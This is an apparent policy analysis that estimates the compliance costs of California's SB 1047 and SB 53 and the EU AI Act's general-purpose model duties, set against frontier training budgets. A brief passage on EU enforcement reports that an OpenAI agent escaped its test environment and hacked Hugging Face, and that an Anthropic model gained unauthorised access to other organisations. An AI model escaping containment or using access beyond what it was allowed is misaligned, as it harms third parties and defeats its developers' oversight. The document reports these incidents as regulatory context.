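# What SB 1047 and the EU's general-purpose AI rules would cost frontier developers, compared with training budgets

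## The two sets of rules and the question of cost

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places overlapping obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies now have to meet them. Both include requirements to write a safety plan, test the model, guard it against theft and report accidents. Part of the argument over SB 1047 was about how much this work would cost. The obvious comparison is with what a developer spends to train such a model.

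### Training runs, compute and FLOP

The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude consist of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how an input becomes an output. In a training run, the developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through the model, measures the errors in its predictions, and adjusts the weights to reduce those errors. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. The processing power a run uses is called compute. Developers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication, and the total indicates the run's size.

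SB 1047 defined a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at that capacity, a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the 10^26 operations at which the bill began to apply, and just under 28 hours to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so real training runs on a cluster of this size would take longer.

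Lawmakers cared about what a model could do, which nobody can observe before the model exists. Compute can serve as a rough proxy because developers plan it in advance, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The timing mattered particularly for the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have required developers to meet their first duties before training began, when there was no model to test.

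Compute is only a proxy for capability. Better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same number of operations, so over time, models at a fixed threshold become more capable than those its drafters had in mind. Both sets of rules allow for this. A California state agency was to reset the compute threshold by regulation from 2027, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can amend its own threshold without new legislation.

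Under SB 1047, a newly trained model counted as a "covered model" only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million. Developers had to calculate that cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. The $100 million threshold therefore applied to the estimated cost of renting the compute, which excludes salaries, data and failed experiments. A company that owns its chips may have spent a quite different sum.

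The bill's compute and dollar thresholds coincide when compute costs one dollar per 10^18 operations ($100 million ÷ 10^26 operations). If rented compute costs more than that, the compute threshold determines which models the bill covers, and if it costs less, the dollar threshold does. At half that price, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. Falling chip prices would therefore have let larger and larger runs stay outside the bill. The state agency could not have changed this, because it could adjust only the compute threshold, and the dollar threshold would have risen only with inflation.

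### SB 1047 and its successor

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1. In the Assembly, legislators amended it in June and again in August. The staff analysis for the June hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), contains an early version of the argument that complying with the bill would cost little. It called the requirements "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". The word "claim" leaves open whether developers actually followed these procedures, and any cost estimate depends heavily on whether they did.

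The bill changed considerably over the summer. The June version required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. A new Frontier Model Division would have received their yearly certifications and accredited auditors, and developers would have needed an auditor's certificate from 2028. The final version changed the standard to "reasonable care", dropped the Division, and had developers report to the state's Attorney General instead. It also brought the start of outside audits forward to January 2026. Cost claims from June 2024 and September 2024 therefore concern different versions of the bill, and the later version was not lighter on every point.

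The Assembly passed the final text on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people use them. He then convened a group of experts, which published its recommendations in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

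The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, the written safety plan (now called a frontier AI framework), incident reports to the state, whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster. It replaced the $100 million condition with a test of company size. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the fuller duties, while smaller developers above the compute threshold publish a short transparency report.

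SB 53 omits several of SB 1047's heavier provisions. It does not require developers to build the capability to shut a model down completely or to hire an outside auditor every year. It also leaves out the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and the customer checks that SB 1047 would have required of computing cluster operators. SB 53 sets no standard of care for testing. A large developer must explain whether and how it assesses catastrophic risk, and then follow its own framework. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, supported SB 53, while the trade groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it.

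### The European timetable

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models are one part of the AI Act, which covers many kinds of AI and mostly concerns uses such as hiring or policing. General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build products on them. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have further duties concerning large-scale harm.

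Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong to this upper class once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the California figure, regardless of what the training cost. The presumption is less rigid than California's threshold, because a provider can argue that its model does not belong in the class, and the Commission can place a model there on other grounds, such as how autonomously it acts or what tools it can use.

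The general-purpose duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that day on. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, according to a client alert from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (WSGR). Its AI Office may now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, require a provider to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to withdraw the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. A package of amendments in 2026, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk uses but did not change these dates.

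| | Compute line | Money condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | more than 10^26 operations | training compute above $100 million at cloud prices | vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | company revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | signed September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk class | presumed above 10^25 FLOP | none | in force; fines possible since August 2026 |

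In guidance for providers, the European Commission called informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. It also noted that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that sets out one accepted way to meet the duties. The Commission's notice of the August change, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that the extra duties address.

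The AI Office took formal steps within weeks, sending its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the Office, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. Providers in the systemic-risk class also received questions about their extra duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed this first use of the powers to the news site Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

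By October the requests had become tied to two incidents from the summer. An agent belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office was pursuing both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and testing.

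The dispute also affects cost, because secure test environments are a legal requirement only if the exemption fails. Otherwise, developers pay for them voluntarily. On 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month.

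### Direct, incremental and total cost

People who argue about the "cost" of such rules often mean different things by it.

Direct compliance cost is the money and staff time that a developer spends to do what a rule requires. It includes engineers' hours running tests, auditors' fees, and lawyers' time answering requests from the AI Office. It excludes penalties, legal liability and delay.

Incremental cost is the part of the direct cost that the developer would not have spent without the rule. Calculating it means comparing each duty with a baseline, the safety work that the developer already does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule requires ten full-time equivalents (FTE, one person's full-time work) for testing and two for reporting, and that the developer already has fourteen people testing and nobody reporting. The direct cost is twelve FTE and the incremental cost is two.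 Subtracting the fourteen existing staff from the twelve required would wrongly show a saving, because the spare testers do not write the reports.

The baseline also changes over time. Developers who signed the Code of Practice in 2025 took on work that many of them might not have been doing in early 2024, so SB 1047 would have added less to their costs in 2026 than at the time of the vote. A fair estimate for the California bill uses 2024 practice as the baseline. Incremental cost also leaves out the freedom a company loses when a voluntary practice becomes mandatory. The company pays nothing extra this year, but it can no longer drop the practice when money is short or a rival is ahead.

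A rule's total cost to a developer is the direct cost plus expected penalties, expected liability and the cost of delay. An expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by the chance that it happens. A fine of 3 percent of turnover is very large, but it adds little to the total for a company confident of complying. A company unsure what "reasonable care" means may expect penalties to add much more.

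### When a cost is decisive

A direct cost is "decisive" if the developer would have taken a different position had that cost been zero and the rest of the rule unchanged. A developer can dislike a cost and complain about it in public even if it did not determine the developer's position.

A little notation makes the condition exact. Let C be the direct cost, and let V be the value that the developer puts on everything else about the rule. V rises with, say, public trust or the knowledge that competitors have to meet the same standard, and it falls with expected liability, penalties and delay. The developer favours the rule if V − C is above zero and opposes it if V − C is below zero. Taking C away turns an opponent into a supporter only when

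0 < V < C.

Direct cost can thus decide a developer's position only if V, the value the developer places on the rest of the rule, is positive but smaller than the cost, C. If fear of lawsuits has already made V strongly negative, the developer opposes the rule whatever compliance costs. When C is small, cost matters only in a narrow range of V.

This is a simplification, because companies can also stay silent or oppose a bill unless legislators amend it, and executives act on principle and habit as well as calculation. Nobody outside the company can observe V, but an outsider can estimate C and compare it with the sums the company commits elsewhere. An outsider can also check whether the company's position shifted when legislators changed provisions that had little to do with direct cost. A company would count only the incremental part of C in its own calculation. Using the full direct cost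 favors the claim that cost was decisive, because if the full amount could not change a company's position, a smaller part of it could not either.

The estimate then takes these steps:

1. List what each set of rules makes a developer do, using the final text of SB 1047 and the EU duties for the systemic-risk class.
2. Compare each duty with what the large developers were already doing at the time, and mark what was new.
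3. Collect what companies, investors and supporters said about cost, and separate remarks about direct cost from remarks about liability or delay.
4. Check what the official figures measure. The "fiscal effect" in a California bill analysis, for example, is the cost to the state's own budget and not to developers.
5. Rebuild the published estimates for the EU rules from their inputs.
6. Price SB 1047 duty by duty, multiplying staff time by pay and adding outside contracts, with a low and a high case for each.
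7. Divide the result by the cost of training, with both figures covering the same period. An annual compliance bill set against a single training run gives too large a share if the developer trains several models a year.
8. Put the result into the test above, and ask how favourably a developer would have had to view the rest of the rule for a sum of that size to tip its position.

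## Listing the duties and finding what was new work

Any list of SB 1047's duties has to be based on the enrolled text, the version both houses passed, because the June 2024 version had different oversight provisions and a different date for the first audits.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Under the enrolled text of SB 1047, developers would have had to do much of the work before training. A developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse with reasonable technical, administrative and physical security, including against "advanced persistent threats", the bill's term for expert attackers with large resources. It would also have had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training run, the model and every copy or modified version it controlled. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the August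 version, developers could choose their own methods for both security and shutdown. The shutdown duty would not have covered copies of openly released weights on other people's machines.

The developer also had to write the safety and security protocol before training began. It had to describe how it would test the model, how the tests allowed for later modifications, and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had followed the protocol. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish a redacted copy, send that copy to the Attorney General and review the protocol every year.

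Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make harmful actions traceable to the model. The same duties applied before any internal use other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company that wanted a new model to write its own software would have had to finish the tests first, so it would have done them earlier but with little added work.

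From January 2026, SB 1047 would have required the developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance, and to publish a redacted version of the audit report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of the model's first use or release, and again every year. The statement would have described the harms the model might cause, the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them, and how the signer had checked compliance.

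Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. An event counted if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been harmed yet. Theft of the weights could qualify, as could a model acting without a user's request.

Besides banning retaliation, the whistleblower provisions required developers to tell staff about their rights and run an anonymous internal reporting channel that contractors' employees could also use. Anyone who reported a concern was entitled to monthly updates. Developers had to share complaints at least quarterly with officers and directors not implicated in them, and keep the records for seven years.

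The customer checks applied to operators of computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the compute for, and judge whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to keep access logs and be able to shut down the customer's resources. A developer that trains on its own machines and rents none of them out has no customers to check. For a company such as Google, which both builds models and sells cloud computing, the work belongs to the cloud business. The inventory below therefore lists the checks but excludes them from the developer's total.

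Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, counted as the developer of a new covered model. The duties began again for that model, which affects how often a developer pays for them.

### What the EU rules require

Article 53 of the AI Act sets the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires technical documentation, documentation for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a training-data summary. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class.

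Article 55 adds duties for that class. Providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure, according to RGPD's *Article 55*, a copy of the text on a compliance website.

This is brief for a law with such large fines, and most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter contains ten commitments, beginning with a Safety and Security Framework, the European counterpart of California's protocol. The provider must define measurable levels of risk, say which it would accept, and forecast when its models will reach the next level. It must also reassess the Framework at least every 12 months.

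Each new model then goes through a full risk assessment before release. The Code specifies four risks that every provider must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and test methods. If one team spends 20 business days on each risk, the total is 80 team-days per model, or four teams working for four weeks. This is only a rough estimate, because some tests cover several risks and providers need not repeat assessments that still hold.

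Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one that has already passed or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. By the day of release, the provider must send the AI Office a Model Report that includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless their capabilities have not changed or a stronger model will replace them within a month.

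The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must show by other adequate means that they comply, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. The inventory below uses the Code for the EU column because most large developers follow it. Meta's costs could be higher or lower.

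### One inventory for both laws

| Duty | SB 1047 | EU rules | When it costs | Output | Does work for one law serve the other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | before training, including against advanced persistent threats | a stated security goal and listed measures | once, then upkeep | engineering change | mostly |
| Full shutdown | before training | no equivalent; provider must restrict or withdraw a model if risk is unacceptable | once, then upkeep | engineering change | little |
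| Written safety plan | protocol, reviewed yearly | Framework, reassessed yearly | once, then yearly | document | mostly |
| Responsible staff | senior staff in charge of compliance | roles from the board down | once, then yearly | document | EU work serves California |
| Risk testing | before first use or release | before release, and again for major updates | per model | test | mostly, from EU to California |
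| Test records | enough detail to repeat the tests | methods, results and samples | per model | document | yes |
| Safeguards | reasonable care | robust against deliberate attack | per model | engineering change | yes |
| Attribution | harms traceable to the model | no equivalent | per model | engineering change | no |
| Outside check | yearly audit of compliance | independent tests of the model | yearly (California), per model (EU) | document (California), test (EU) | little |
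| Report to the authority | signed statement within 30 days, then yearly | Model Report, with six-monthly updates for top models | per model, then at intervals | document | partly |
| Incident reports | within 72 hours | within 2 to 15 days, with follow-ups | per incident, plus a standing process | document | partly |
| Whistleblowers | notice, anonymous channel, regular updates | no retaliation, yearly notice | once, then yearly | document and reporting channel | partly |
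| Monitoring after release | yearly re-evaluation of safeguards | continuous, with free access for outside evaluators | yearly | test | partly |
| Technical, copyright and training-data papers | none | Article 53 | per model; copyright policy once | document | no |
| Customer checks | cluster operators only | none | per customer | document and engineering change | no |

The timing column matters because developers release models at different rates. In any year, a developer's direct cost is

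C = S + Y + nM + kI.

S is the start-up work, which falls to zero after the first year, and Y is the yearly work. M is the work for each of n models, and I is the work for each of k incidents. Under SB 1047, a developer with three new covered models in a year would have tested three models and filed three opening statements. The audit duty applied to the developer rather than to each model, so on the most natural reading the developer would have needed one audit.

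For the same company, n is larger in Europe because the compute threshold is ten times lower. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU duties, but SB 1047 would not have covered it.

SB 1047 and the EU rules overlap mostly in their central duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of commitments on advanced AI, including SB 1047 and the Code. All nine included a safety plan, publication of that plan in some form, a risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. A developer could write one plan with separate annexes for California and Brussels. The tests transfer less evenly because the EU's list of risks is wider. EU testing would cover most of what California wanted, but tests designed only for California would leave out harmful manipulation.

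Security work also carries over, but the two rules cover different attackers. The Code requires protection against at least insiders and outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. SB 1047 covered better-resourced attackers, but only required protection appropriate to the model's risks. Any extra spending this would have meant above the European minimum is among the harder costs to estimate, because defending against a state can cost far more than defending against a criminal group.

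One team could report incidents to both authorities but would need two sets of criteria. SB 1047 allowed 72 hours for any reportable incident. The Code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A provider must also send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

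An audit and an outside evaluation need different people, though the two duties look similar. SB 1047's auditor would have checked whether the company had followed the law and its own protocol, while the Code's evaluators test what the model can do. A developer that had paid for one would still have had to pay for most of the other.

### What developers already did in 2024

The UK government announced in May 2024, three months before the final votes on SB 1047, that sixteen companies had made voluntary safety pledges at a summit in Seoul. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The text of the pledges, available as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is the best single record of what the industry said it would do without a law.

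The signatories promised to assess risks before releasing a model and, where appropriate, during training. They would set thresholds for intolerable risk, describe how they would stay below them, and, in extreme cases, not develop or deploy a model. They would assign roles and resources, and publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also affirmed existing good practices, such as internal and external red-teaming and investing in security for unreleased model weights.

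Some of SB 1047's duties have no counterpart in the companies' promises, which did not include a shutdown capability, a yearly compliance audit, a signed statement to a regulator, a deadline for reporting incidents or an internal channel for whistleblowers. On attribution, the companies promised only to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images.

Senator Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. He was largely right that they had already promised the plan, the testing and the safeguards, but the evidence on whether they kept those promises is mixed. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four developers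 that had agreed to let the UK's AI safety institute test models before release had not yet provided access. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found companies keeping earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, with the weakest record on securing model weights. That matters for cost because security is an engineering duty and probably among the expensive ones.

Fewer companies had also published frameworks in 2024 than the pledges suggest. Anthropic's dates from September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by the time of the Seoul summit. The safety report counted at least twelve companies with published or announced frameworks in November 2025, and more than half of those frameworks were announced that year. If the total was exactly twelve, at most five existed before 2025.

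Whether a promised but unwritten framework counts as existing practice depends on what the company would have done without the rule. Several large signatories published one, which suggests that the bill would have added little for them on this point. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six Seoul signatories that still had none at the time, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI. For these six, a mandatory framework would have been new work despite the pledge.

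The right baseline for the EU duties is mid-2025, just before they began to apply, but it is harder to isolate. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code with the frameworks then in force at leading companies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions date from spring 2025, while Meta's, xAI's and Google DeepMind's all date from after the Code's publication on 10 July. A company may have revised its framework partly to fit the Code, and counting that revision as voluntary would understate the Code's cost.

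Most of the frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, so harmful manipulation was additional work for many providers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found the commitments vague. A company that adopted every leading practice then in use would have scored only 52 percent. The paper's criteria differ from the Code's, but the result makes it unlikely that many companies already met the Code's standard, which often requires the "state of the art".

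### How the choice of baseline changes the estimate

The table below marks each duty for four cases. A duty is "existing" if a pledge, framework or law already covered essentially all of it, "partly" new if one covered some of it, and "new" if none did. The second column is for a developer with a published framework in August 2024, and the third is for one with no pledge or framework. The fourth is for a company that must already follow SB 53 and has signed the Code, if SB 1047 took effect in December 2026. The last column marks the EU duties for a developer with a framework in mid-2025. The table treats California's yearly re-evaluation of safeguards as part of the safety plan.

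| Duty | SB 1047, framework, 2024 | SB 1047, no framework, 2024 | SB 1047, under SB 53 and the Code, 2026 | EU duties, framework, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| Full shutdown | new | new | new | – |
| Written safety plan | partly | new | existing | partly |
| Responsible staff | existing | new | existing | partly |
| Risk testing | existing | partly | existing | partly |
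| Test records | partly | new | existing | partly |
| Safeguards | existing | partly | existing | existing |
| Attribution | partly | new | partly | – |
| Outside check | new | new | new | partly |
| Report to the authority | new | new | partly | partly |
| Incident reports | new | new | partly | new |
| Whistleblowers | new | new | existing | new |
| Monitoring after release | – | – | – | partly |
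| Article 53 papers | – | – | – | partly |
| **New share, all duties equal** | **58%** | **88%** | **33%** | **54%** |

The last row shows the share of the twelve duties in each column that was new work, counting an existing duty as 0, a partly new duty as ½ and a new duty as 1. The developer with a framework in 2024 had four partly new and five new duties, which add up to 7 out of 12, or 58 percent. The share of new work in the same bill is therefore 33, 58 or 88 percent depending on the baseline, and 100 percent if existing practice is ignored.

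Marking a duty as new is a judgement. Shutdown counts as new because no pledge covered it, but any company can already stop its own servers, so the extra work may be small. The whistleblower duties also count as new, although California's labour code already protected employees who report violations of law. Counting both as new raises the estimate.

Equal weights are also unrealistic, since testing a model takes far more effort than filing a statement. Suppose, with invented weights, that a direct cost of 100 units consists of 60 for testing and safeguards together, 22 for cybersecurity and 2 for each of the other nine duties. The developer with a framework then has 24 units of new work, with 11 from security and 13 from the nine small duties. The developer without one has 59 units, with 30 from testing and safeguards, 11 from security and 18 from the small duties. The company under SB 53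 and the Code in 2026 has 18 units.

If testing makes up most of the cost, a well-prepared developer's incremental cost falls to about a quarter of the total, and an unprepared developer pays about two and a half times as much as a well-prepared one. Under equal weights, it pays only one and a half times as much. The assumption about how much testing costs therefore matters more than any single mark in the table, and so does the assumption that the testing really happened. If a developer had done only half the tests its framework described, the mark should be "partly", which adds up to 30 units to its incremental cost.

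The EU column is the most sensitive to the value given to "partly", because nine of its twelve duties are marked that way, against four for SB 1047 in 2024. If "partly" means a quarter of the work is new, the EU share falls to 35 percent, and if it means three quarters, the share rises to 73 percent. For SB 1047, the same change moves the share only from 50 to 67 percent. In California, the new work would have been largely separate items, such as the audit and the signed statement, that can be priced one at a time. The EU rules mostly deepen work that was already under way, so the added cost is harder to separate.

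METR's comparison of the laws shows that SB 1047 would now add less because SB 53 already requires a public framework and incident reports, normally within 15 days. The 2026 baseline will also change as other state laws take effect. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline from January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits of compliance from January 2028. Once a company has to meet both, incident reports and the audit become existing work, and the equal-weight share of new work falls from 33 to 21 percent. The shutdown duty would still be new, as CSIS found no such duty in any newer bill in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

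### Developers without a framework

A company without a framework needs people to decide which risks matter, choose thresholds, design tests and give someone the authority to hold back a release. A company that has already done this can adapt its framework to a new law with some legal and editorial work.

The California Legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had made published frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers report consistently enough to protect the public. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of compliance cases, reproduces the finding.

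Much of the extra cost is for start-up work, the S in the formula, so the first year costs the most. Some of this work has become cheaper since 2024. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a free template that draws mainly on the Code, and any company may copy it. It saves drafting time, though the company still has to run the tests and secure the weights. The Code also allows smaller companies to put less detail in their Model Reports, make a single board member primarily responsible for risk oversight, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

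SB 1047 had no comparable relief for small companies whose models exceeded its thresholds, because its scope depended on the model. A start-up that spent more than $100 million on compute for one training run would have had the same duties as Google, but fewer existing staff and fewer models over which to spread the initial and yearly costs.

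## What companies, investors and supporters said about cost

Opponents of SB 1047 focused much of their argument about cost on start-ups. A cost claim is usable in an estimate only if it includes a sum and makes clear who would pay and whether the sum covers direct compliance or something else, such as liability, delay or business lost by other companies. Few of the claims from 2024 meet those conditions.

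Ten letters and lobbying papers from that year contain no dollar figure for a developer's compliance costs. Anthropic wrote two, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote one each, and business and policy groups wrote the other six. Some of the complaints are about provisions that legislators removed in mid-August.

### The business groups

In its *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce urged Assembly members in late August to vote no on SB 1047. It expected the combination of regulatory inconsistency, "high compliance costs" and "significant liability risks" to have a "potentially devastating impact". The Chamber repeated that sentence unchanged on 6 September when it asked Newsom for a veto (California Chamber of Commerce, 2024). The co-signers included the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechNet and the National Venture Capital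 Association.

That sentence doesn't specify how much of the damage would come from compliance spending, but the rest of both papers suggests it would be a small part. Their headings concern liability for what third parties do with a model, customer checks, the shutdown duty and vague definitions.

In its veto request, the Chamber warned that California could lose "tens of millions of dollars" in future tax revenue if AI businesses invested elsewhere. The state would bear this loss, not developers, and the Chamber showed no calculation for it.

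Other large numbers in the debate measure the value of the technology. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) cites a McKinsey estimate that generative AI will contribute $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. A presentation by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) repeats the range and adds a Goldman Sachs estimate of almost $7 trillion over ten years. To calculate the cost of SB 1047 from such a sum, one would need to know what fraction of it the bill would have destroyed, which the U.S. Chamber did not give. One ten-thousandth of McKinsey's range is $260 million to $440 million a year, and one millionth is $2.6 million to $4.4 million.

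The best argument in the California Chamber's papers is about liability. Someone could fine-tune a released model on weapons data that the original developer had deliberately left out, and the Chamber expected the original developer to be held responsible for the result. A lawsuit over a stranger's work years later is much harder to budget for than tests. The bill's final text limited this exposure to harms that the developer had caused or materially enabled, and required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. Any remaining exposure is expected liability, which in the test for a decisive cost belongs in V, the value a developer puts on the rest of the rule, rather than in C, the direct cost.

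One coalition came closer to naming direct costs. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, written before the August rewrite, the signatories predicted that following safety guidance from several sources and paying fees to the Frontier Model Division would be "expensive and time consuming". The fees would have been a direct cost. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June version let the Division charge developers fees, including one for each certification, to cover its reasonable costs, so its budget would have capped the total. Legislators removed the Division from the bill in August, so the complaint about fees did not apply to the version they passed.

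The R Street coalition's second point, about competitors who train later, did hold up. Suppose, with invented prices, that a run just above 10^26 operations costs $105 million. If cloud prices fall by 10 percent over the next six months, a rival's identical run costs $94.5 million and the bill doesn't cover it, while the earlier developer must keep filing yearly statements for as long as it offers its model. The earlier developer's direct cost hasn't changed, but it now puts that company at a disadvantage.

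Eight groups, among them NetChoice (2024), the Chamber of Progress and the Bay Area Council, told Newsom in August that the bill meant "burdensome compliance costs" and uncertainty about which models it covered. They said the uncertainty arose because the threshold depended on the average market price of cloud computing, while large customers negotiate their own prices, with incentives and discounts for long contracts. For example, at a hypothetical list price of $1.20 per 10^18 operations, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations costs $144 million, which is above the bill's $100 million threshold. After a 40 percent discount it costs $86.4 million, which is below the threshold. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations costs $600 million or $360 million, so the bill covers it at either price. The uncertainty was real for runs near the threshold, but smaller than the groups suggested, because the bill relied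 on the developer's own reasonable assessment of the average price.

Some objections concerned costs to companies that had no duties under the bill. Engine (2024), a group that speaks for start-ups, argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open-source models, which spare small companies the expensive part of building AI. The AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Meta and IBM, objected to "undue burdens" on open-source development. If these groups were right, a start-up would pay more for a model or settle for a worse one. That could be a large cost to the economy, but it would not appear in the developer's accounts.

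Engine also said that certifying a model as safe before training it was guesswork. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) had gone further in a March letter, describing requirements as "impractical, if not technically infeasible". The March version required developers to make a positive safety determination before training a covered model. If no developer could do this, no amount of spending would achieve compliance. The August version moved the specific tests to the period before release, so companies could plan and pay for the work.

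### Start-ups, lawyers and the $100 million threshold

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), often called a16z, made the most detailed case against the bill in a 2 August reply to a letter from Senator Wiener, before the bill was rewritten. The firm managed more than $35 billion in committed capital and had stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, so it knew what start-ups spend and had a direct interest in the outcome.

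Andreessen Horowitz first objected to the cost of certification. The version of SB 1047 then in print required a company to describe, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms its model might cause and how far its protocol might fail to prevent them. The firm wrote that large software companies have "armies of lawyers" for such work, while start-ups would need expensive outside lawyers. It expected the lawyers to advise their clients to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. It also named the security measures, the written protocol, the yearly reviews and the auditor as costs. It expected audits to be especially hard because AI safety had no standard measures for an auditor to apply.

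The reasoning about fixed costs is sound, because a legal cost that does not depend on the size of the model takes up ten times as large a share of a $100 million training budget as of a $1 billion one. Removing perjury from SB 1047 in August ended the threat of criminal charges, but a senior officer still had to sign a statement of compliance, and a careful officer would still want a lawyer to read it. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that the oversight duties "may appear to be simple" to a large, established company. Its claim about direct cost therefore concerned start-ups that train covered models, and how much it matters depends on how many of those there were.

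Andreessen Horowitz expected SB 1047 to cover many start-ups. It called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because even early-stage AI companies routinely exceeded it, and cited start-ups that had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the threshold applied to the cost of compute for a single model at cloud prices, not to money raised. A hypothetical start-up that raised $300 million might spend $180 million on compute, divided between experiments and several models. If its largest run used $70 million of that, none of its models would be covered.

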